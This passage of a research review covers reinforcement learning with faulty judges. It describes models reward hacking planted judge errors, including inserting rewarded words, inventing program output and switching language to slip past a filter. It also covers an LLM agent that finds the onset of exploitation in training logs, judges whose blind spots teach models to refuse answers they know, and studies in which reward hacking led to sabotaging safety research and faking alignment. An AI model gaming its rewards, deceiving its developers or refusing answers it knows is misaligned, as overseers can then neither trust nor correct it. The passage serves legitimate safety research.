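| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
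| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues class the random errors and the systematic false negatives as delays. That label understates the harm to OLMo3-7B in the run where the judge rejected half of all right answers, which ended 13.5 points behind. The systematic false positives did far more harm, producing plateaus in most cases and a collapse with "python".

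Learning plateaus when the judge accepts nearly everything. With the 10% tolerance, this happened by about step 50. A model that has plateaued may still be able to do the sums. The Qwen model rewarded for "Certainly" found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of problems, close to the 91.0% for the model trained on correct verdicts, but its training stalled before it gave right answers reliably.

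### Why one word was worse than another

The judge treated "Certainly" and "python" the same way. Early in training, an ordinary answer scored 1 about one time in five, while an answer with the rewarded word always scored 1, so the models learned to use the word. But the two words led to different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly!" went on to work through the sum as usual. Answers with "python" contained a program followed by its supposed output, which the model had to invent because it could not run code. For one sum whose correct answer was 79.637, the model invented −33.054.

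Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct judge would give to the answers containing the rewarded feature:

C(t) = (1 / |S|) × the sum of A*(y) over all answers y in S,

where t is the feature, S is the set of answers that contain it, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y under correct verdicts. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, with correct advantages of 1 and −1. If only the two right answers contain the feature, its conditional advantage is 1. If one right answer and both wrong ones contain it, the conditional advantage is −1/3. A positive value means that the feature tends to accompany right answers.

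To test the measure, they trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the rewarded feature. Four examples show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

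A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first example, the model copied its instructions repeatedly and never gave an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or not, because they spread along with the right answers. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage died out and did no harm. The model probably became good at sums before the phrase could take over, and by then ordinary answers scored nearly as well. Each phrase was tested in only one run. All of the phrases started in 5–15% of answers, so the experiment does not cover truly rare triggers.

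The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not harm it. How consistently the judge makes the error also matters. When the judge accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error.

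### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

A judge that accepts answers within 10% of the right one accepts anything from 90 to 110 when the right answer is 100. Egashira and colleagues halved this range so that the judge accepted errors on only one side, for example from 100 to 110. The new judge made strictly fewer false positives at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo3-7B.

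The position of the right answer within the accepted range explains why. A model that cannot calculate exactly does best by aiming at the middle of the range. In a symmetric range, the middle is the right answer. In the one-sided range, the middle is 105, and aiming at 100 risks landing just below the range, so the model learns to overestimate. A judge's error rate before training does not show this difference.

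### How models worked around false negatives

In the most extreme test of false negatives, the judge rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models got around the rule and then learned to do the sums. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese. OLMo3-7B padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language-detection program misidentify the language. The true reward depended only on whether the sum was right, so neither change lowered it.

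Such workarounds exist only if the judge still accepts some form of the answer. If it rejects every answer on a topic, rewording doesn't help, and the model learns nothing about that topic.

### Using a correct checker some of the time

A developer may be able to use a correct checker for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays. This only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the correct checker on every second step prevented it.

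In most cases the models kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty judge then accepted everything and had no further influence, so all later learning came from the steps with the correct checker. A developer who looked only at the true reward would think the model had been repaired, although it still inserted the word it had learned from the faulty judge.

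### Planting a bias in an LLM judge

Open-ended tasks have no program that can compute the right score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two LLM judges in its test environment, CHERRL. One scores each answer against a rubric. The other checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the score if it is there. Because the rubric score and the bonus are separate, the researchers can see when the model starts getting the bonus in ways that lower its rubric score. The rubric judge has biases too, so its score only approximates the true reward.

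They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with four rewarded features each. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the full score and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings:

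| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
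| Health | Output format | – | Never |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53. Within each task, higher ratios were associated with earlier onset, although three points per task are weak evidence. The mechanism is probably similar to the one behind conditional advantage, in that training spreads a feature faster if it often appears in good answers.

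Because exploitation can start late, the phrases that Egashira and colleagues found harmless in runs of no more than 300 steps might have been exploited in longer runs. Self-praise was associated with failure in both of Wang and colleagues' tasks, yet the model began exploiting it after more than 450 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the two settings without exploitation were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

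Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The output format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus had little effect on the speed of exploitation.

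Exploitation also harmed performance on separate tests. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general test scored by an LLM judge, was less reliable at revealing the damage. Among models trained to follow instructions, the one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on this test, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences that the models had learned to satisfy.

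### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test an LLM agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. For each training step, the agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the model is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which the exploitation began.

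The best version of the agent found exploitation in all six runs. It placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the output format had spread gradually. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six runs, probably because self-praise or a blessing looks harmless in a single answer. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

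### Several errors at once

Real judges have many faults at once, and their effects do not simply add up. Egashira and colleagues combined two of their planted errors in one judge, which rejected answers in English and otherwise accepted any answer containing "Certainly". Qwen3-1.7B again switched to Chinese, which also stopped it from writing "Certainly", so the errors only slowed its training. OLMo3-7B collapsed, although neither error had caused a collapse on its own.

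Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main tests on OLMo3-32B and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse, but could run only half as many training steps. A larger model may already be better at arithmetic and so gain less from exploiting the judge's error, or it may produce more of the features that a judge wrongly rewards. Experiments on arithmetic with a single planted error can't show which effect is stronger.

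## Which of a judge's verdicts affect questions outside the training set

The experiments with planted errors mostly tested models on new problems of the kind they had trained on, which leaves open how a verdict on one question changes a model's answer to a different one. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs with factual questions. The models learned general patterns in a judge's verdicts, such as a tendency to reject answers on one topic, but very little of the judge's information about individual answers.

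### Rewarding a model for "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short trivia questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always scored 0.5. With an error-free judge, answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty and 750 questions from one public collection (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open). The model usually saw each question about five times in training and was then tested on roughly 750 new questions from the same collection.

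The simplest judge was an answer key that compared strings. Five others were open language models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each was given only the question and the answer, and output a probability that the answer was correct. In some runs, one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, was also given the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also judged without a key. Yue and Vance defined the true reward by counting an answer as right if either the key or a separate audit by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of a sample.

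A threshold converts a small judge's probability into a verdict. The table shows the Qwen3.5 judge's false-negative (FN) and false-positive (FP) rates on Llama's answers to PopQA questions at four thresholds. An answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP, and the break-even column gives the p at which this equals 0.5.

| Threshold | Right answers rejected (FN) | Wrong answers accepted (FP) | Break-even | "I don't know" on new questions |
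|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the default | 13% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.80, as lenient as the answer key | 26% | 18% | 57% | 26% |
| 0.94, accepts about half of answers | 42% | 6% | 85% | 48% |
| 0.98, accepts about 35% of answers | 56% | 2% | none | 61% |

At the default threshold, guessing is almost always better than abstaining, and Llama learned to answer nearly every question. A higher threshold teaches the model to abstain, but the judge then rejects many answers that it rates as probably right. Any judge this strict, accepting only 35% of all answers, must reject at least 58% of the right ones, because 83% of Llama's answers were right.

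At the strictest threshold, even an answer the model is certain of earns an average reward of only 0.44, less than "I don't know" earns. Answering is better rewarded only on questions where the judge scores more leniently than usual, so training rewards the model for recognizing those questions. This arithmetic gives only the direction of the effect, and a rule based on expected reward failed to predict how the judges would differ.

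### Rewarded mistakes stayed on their own questions

The models memorised wrong answers that lenient judges had rewarded. To isolate a judge's influence, Yue and Vance took the wrong answers of the model it had trained and compared how often that judge and other judges accepted them. The rates differed by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

Another judge made errors that followed no pattern a model could learn. It converted each pair of question and wrong answer into an arbitrary number, and accepted the answer if that number fell in a fixed set containing 35% of the possible values. After training, this judge accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

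Models needed repetition to memorise an answer. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points the second time a model saw a question and by 24–28 points by the fifth. Another hundred training steps without extra repetition added at most 3 points.

Training with a lenient judge still led to more wrong answers on new questions, because the model never learned to abstain. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its default threshold, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

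### Little of a judge's knowledge carried over

Correct verdicts on single answers had almost as little effect on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained model following a simple rule. Under this rule, the untrained model samples 32 answers to every question and says "I don't know" as often as the trained model does, choosing the questions where the fewest samples agree. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and models trained with the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 points above it, but both of these differences were within the margin of error.

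These averages could hide a model that learned some facts and lost others, so Yue and Vance also tracked each question separately. With the three best-informed judges, training changed 1.5–2.0% of answers from wrong to right and 1.1–1.5% from right to wrong. Some answers change under any judge. Subtracting the changes in models trained without any outside information leaves about 1% of answers corrected through the judges' knowledge.

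On a new question, the model has no judge but can use its own confidence. During training, the judge could only choose among answers the model already gave. The model learned to do in one attempt roughly what it could already do by sampling 32 answers and taking a vote. This usefully reduces computation but adds few facts to what the model knows.

The KL penalty helped keep the models' answers to new questions stable. Training changed 8–17% of these answers with the penalty and 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy fell from about 75% to 39%.

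### Twelve answers about former capitals

The judges' false negatives had much wider effects outside the training set when they were concentrated on one kind of question. PopQA has many questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", and the small judges gave lower probabilities to correct answers about states that no longer exist. The Qwen3.5 judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, below the strictest threshold of 0.98.

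Llama answered twelve of the training questions about former states correctly, but at the strictest threshold this judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the model on 270 other former states. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of them. After training, it replied "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered for 99% of the present-day countries whose capitals it could name before training.

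To check that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance removed the judge and trained models on a fixed copy of another strict judge's rejections. They changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers, which they set by hand. The table shows how many of the known capitals of former states the models then refused to give, averaged over two runs.

| Answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama | Qwen |
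|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts among 750 questions were thus enough to make Llama withhold answers to most of a category. The first row shows the effect of strictness alone, though its 31% is the average of two Llama runs that were far apart, at 9% and 54%. A cleaner test used a judge as lenient as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when that judge accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges of the two conditions did not overlap.

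Llama distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One strict judge, based on OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. Across the four strict judges tested this way, Llama refused to give 62–95% of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted. The effect was weaker in Qwen. It usually refused a smaller share of former capitals than its judge rejected, but it still withheld 31–58% of those the judge would have accepted.

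The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. A test that forces an answer would therefore show almost no damage, although a user would still get no answer.

Which questions a judge rejected mattered more than how many it rejected. Some hand-built judges rejected whole types of question but accepted the answers about capitals. Models trained with these judges abstained on about two thirds of new questions but withheld at most 2% of the former capitals. When a judge rejected a similar number of arbitrarily chosen questions, including many about former and present-day capitals, Llama withheld 95% of the former capitals and 60% of the present-day ones. A sharp boundary appeared only when the judge rejected answers about former states and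 accepted similar answers about other countries.

### Patterns that spread

Yue and Vance put different errors on one scale by dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| The judge's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects many right answers on a random half of each question type | 4% |
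| Accepts particular wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge happens to reject | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

The errors at the bottom depend on something the model can see in a new question or in its own answer, while those at the top depend on details that carry no information about other questions. The model also learned patterns without repetition. A strict judge's rejections spread to other questions about as strongly when the model saw 3,840 questions once as when it saw 750 questions five times. Image classifiers likewise learn patterns before they memorise exceptions.

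A model can use the same form of answer on any question, so a judge's preference about form spreads easily to new questions. When a judge rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Such a preference can help as well as harm. Training with the OLMo-2 judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct. Sonnet may have graded some of the longer answers too leniently in its audit, but most of those that Yue and Vance read plainly corrected a year or place.

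The models lost country questions as well as capitals. The strict judges had also rejected 62% of Llama's confident, correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". On 2,569 new PopQA questions, models trained with these judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered before. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. When the judges were as lenient as the answer key, the models no longer lost country questions, but Llama still lost about 40% of the former capitals with two of the four judges.

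### Why averages and juries missed the loss

A developer who monitored only accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" would probably have missed the problem. Models trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that produced the same overall rate of abstention. The strict judges changed which kinds of question the models refused but did not increase the total number of refusals. Also, only eleven of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former capitals that Llama knew, so losing all eleven answers would lower its true reward by less than one point.

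Combining judges did not help when the combined judge was as strict as the individual ones. Yue and Vance formed a jury of five models from different developers, which accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the models trained with it withheld 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. The judges often made the same mistakes. On PopQA, for each of the four main judges, at least two of the other three also rejected 76–88% of the right answers it rejected. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, but Yue and Vance did not train models with it.

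The recommended alternative is to check the judge by category. Before training, a developer collects answers that the untrained model gives in nearly all its samples, has the judge score them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. This needs no answer key, since about nine in ten such answers were right. After training, the developer counts refusals for each kind of question.

The check works only if someone chooses the right categories. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of ten PopQA types because most of them concerned familiar countries, which hid the problem with former states. At strict thresholds, the counts predicted moderately well which types Llama would later refuse most often, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50. With a judge as lenient as the answer key, the correlation was only 0.14.

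### When the answer key rejects right answers

An answer key can cause the same kind of harm. The NQ-open key listed few acceptable wordings and rejected 37–39% of the answers judged right in the audit, compared with 4–13% on the other two collections. The rejected answers were to all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse questions in general. Llama answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and its true reward fell to 59.8, from 61.1 before training. In four of six Qwen runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

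The models from those four runs had also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the answer "I don't know", the models answered 4% of new questions correctly, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

Random errors can change what a model learns when one option has a fixed reward. Here, the model can answer "I don't know" and score 0.5 regardless of the judge's errors. If the key rejects 38% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer must have an 81% chance of being right before it earns more on average than abstaining. The theory that random errors only slow learning does not cover this case.

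### Training on the model's own majority answer

Since so little of the judge's knowledge carried over, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and question collection, this method averaged 0.2 points below training with the real answer key, with a margin of error of about one point. None of its 18 runs collapsed into constant refusal. The models withheld 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals.

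The method failed where the model was overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, so training rewarded guesses that should have scored less than "I don't know". Qwen ended up 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples closed the gap, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right number, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate. Too strict a requirement brings back the original problem, as when all 32 samples had to agree and Llama withheld its answers for 59% of the former capitals.

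Models trained with better-informed judges still scored somewhat higher overall. Those trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than models trained on their own majority answers, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. At its normal threshold, neither judge caused the models to lose any correct answers about former capitals.

Yue and Vance also tried keeping a small judge lenient and rewarding "I don't know" with 0.85 instead of 0.5. This avoided losing the category, but the judge still rewarded wrong answers. The Qwen model gave about twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen3.5 judge as with the answer key.

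### How far the trivia results reach

All of this evidence comes from short factual answers and models of at most eight billion parameters. Three smaller models showed the same patterns more weakly. Both lost categories are types of PopQA question. Yue and Vance wrote the list of former states by hand after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data, but before running any model or judge on the list. The list is therefore a fair test of that blind spot, but it doesn't show how common such blind spots are.

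Yue and Vance tried once to extend the work to longer answers, but the result was inconclusive. They collected two untrained models' answers to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories and had two judges score them. The judges' mistaken rejections were not concentrated in any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and they trained no models on this task. It is unknown whether a judge's mistaken rejections on a topic spread in the same way through essays or conversations.

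### From exploited tests to other misconduct

A faulty judge might also affect a model's behavior on questions unrelated to the task the judge scores. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples themselves, so their experiment did not show whether a model would change in the same way after discovering that a judge rewards cheating.

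MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that it can. They used coding tasks from the company's own training in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. The model first learned about these loopholes from its instructions or from synthetic documents (invented articles and papers used as training text). After reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the tests, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

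According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three countermeasures worked: preventing the exploitation, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat on the tests, but the misconduct does not spread beyond them.

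### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the instructions described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them, but misconduct beyond this cheating was less consistent. Among runs that trained on synthetic documents and learned to cheat, the average misconduct rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

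Even the highest figure came almost entirely from one test. In that run, the model framed a human colleague for breaking trading rules in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on any other test. Some models also became more misaligned after training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, though they tried it only on a 7-billion-parameter model.

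Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with a larger model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it instructions that described the loopholes. Misconduct rose as the model began to exploit the tests, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, the models cheated just as much in training but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never cheated. The effect of the same faulty verdicts therefore depended on what the instructions said about cheating.

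Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this message in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploiting tests as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of the practice and defended it in debate. But after reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models without the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37–0.55 per run compared with 0.25–0.36. Some of this difference existed before reinforcement learning. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore poorly predicted how the training would affect it.

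The main contrary evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks that contained loopholes, without telling the models about them. Both models found and exploited many of the loopholes. The cheating partly spread to new tasks, mostly in programming, but misconduct stayed near zero on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The models kept cheating during further training under instructions that called it unsafe and unacceptable, but this did not produce wider misconduct either.

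The choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both models became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned separate tricks, whereas a model trained on synthetic documents may learn to treat cheating as a single trait belonging to a malicious character. Such documents cannot be essential, because Jose and Stastny found wider misconduct without them. But Jose and Stastny's instructions did describe the loopholes, so telling a model about cheating in some form may matter. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

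The evidence that cheating spreads to new tasks is stronger than the evidence that it leads to other kinds of misconduct. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a simple test environment also cheated on two standard sets of programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, perhaps because cheating was also harder there.

### What influences how far misconduct spreads

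Most other researchers studying emergent misalignment fine-tune models on bad examples, so their results apply only indirectly to judges. However, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect after reinforcement learning. But when Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping the training early often prevented it.

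Similarity to the training data also matters, as it did for the former capitals. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. A few tests on distant topics could therefore miss misconduct closer to the training tasks.

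Training can favour a broad change in behaviour even when every example is narrow. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fitted the training data better than misconduct confined to one topic. A model could learn the confined version if a KL penalty limited how far it moved from the original model. But good test results after such a countermeasure may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misconduct that appears only in certain contexts.

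Faults can also spread within a judge, from one subject to others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers, either all medical or all financial, in which plausible but harmful advice was labelled as better. One reward model that had never preferred the harmful answer before fine-tuning did so afterwards in 86% or more of test pairs from the seven other areas of advice, such as law and home safety. Its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about five points.

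On general open-ended questions, the same reward model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. Even so, a few bad labels on one topic could give a judge the kind of consistent bias that spread most easily in Yue and Vance's experiments. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with these reward models, so nobody has yet shown that a language model would learn to give harmful advice from them.

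## Training runs with real language-model judges and critics

An ordinary LLM judge has many weaknesses that nobody has identified in advance, so researchers who train with one estimate its errors by comparing its verdicts with an answer key it cannot see or with a stronger judge's verdicts. Either comparison can show whether the trained model is improving or only getting more favorable verdicts from the judge.

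### How a judge's opinion becomes a reward

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares the trained model's final answer with the answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) showed the judge a mathematics problem and a solution, asked whether the final answer was correct, and converted the judge's relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a reward between 0 and 1.

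For open-ended requests, the judge can give a quality score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for a score from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4.

A rubric divides the decision into smaller ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

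(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge credits the first and third, the reward is 0.7. If it also credits the second by mistake, the reward rises to 1.

### Errors in what a critic writes

A critic's mistake can enter the training text word for word. This could happen in Constitutional AI, where Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rewritten answers. In a second stage, which they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compared pairs of answers against a written principle, and its choices trained a reward model. A mistake at that stage becomes only one wrong preference among many.

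A critic can do harm just because it lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* varied what three judges could see on seven benchmarks and found that this mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. When the critic could not see the material that an answer had to respect, its feedback made answers to questions worse than the first drafts. The same happened on instruction-following tasks, where each further round of revision did more damage. Showing the critic the user's request without the constraints did not prevent this, perhaps because the critic kept asking for changes that broke rules it could not see.

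*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how errors can also enter a model's instructions. In Wahi's systems for reviewing contracts and compliance documents, one language model diagnoses mistakes and a second edits the reviewing model's prompt. When a software fault reversed some of the human labels, the second model deleted correct compliance rules to make the reviews agree with the corrupted labels. A third model approves or rejects the edits, and the editing model uses its past written objections when it tries again. Wahi warns that the editing model may therefore learn to satisfy the third model without solving the problem. Because these systems change only prompts, a person can read and correct the errors, which are harder to find when fine-tuning puts them into a model's weights.

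### Which way checkers err

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of mathematics checkers on 8,000 answers to questions from four datasets. They used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched the key, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample. When the answers came from a strong reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers accepted by the three rule-based checkers were correct. But the simplest checker rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the other two rejected 7–8%. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder datasets and from stronger models. On general science questions, they rejected 42–65% of correct answers.

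A language model can recover some of the correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. Huang and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model the answer key and the answers that the best-known rule-based checker had rejected. The model accepted about half of the correct answers, but about a third of all the answers it accepted were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is rule-based or an LLM. The results above fit the common view that rule-based checkers mostly reject right answers and LLM judges mostly accept wrong ones, but two other cases don't. Test suites for code follow fixed rules but often accept wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. When Huang and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model without the rule-based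 checker, it rejected 22–28% of right answers, while 95–99% of the answers it accepted were right.

Judges without a reference answer are often more lenient, but they vary widely. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers, and the judges then accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers to school mathematics questions, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13% of its own. How many wrong answers a judge accepts also depends on which model wrote them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

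### A language model as a second opinion

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a combined checker. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the program rejected. The table shows the best result of each run. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

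| Checker used in training | Mathematics, first dataset | Mathematics, second dataset | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an unmodified 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and an existing specialised checker | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the team's own fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

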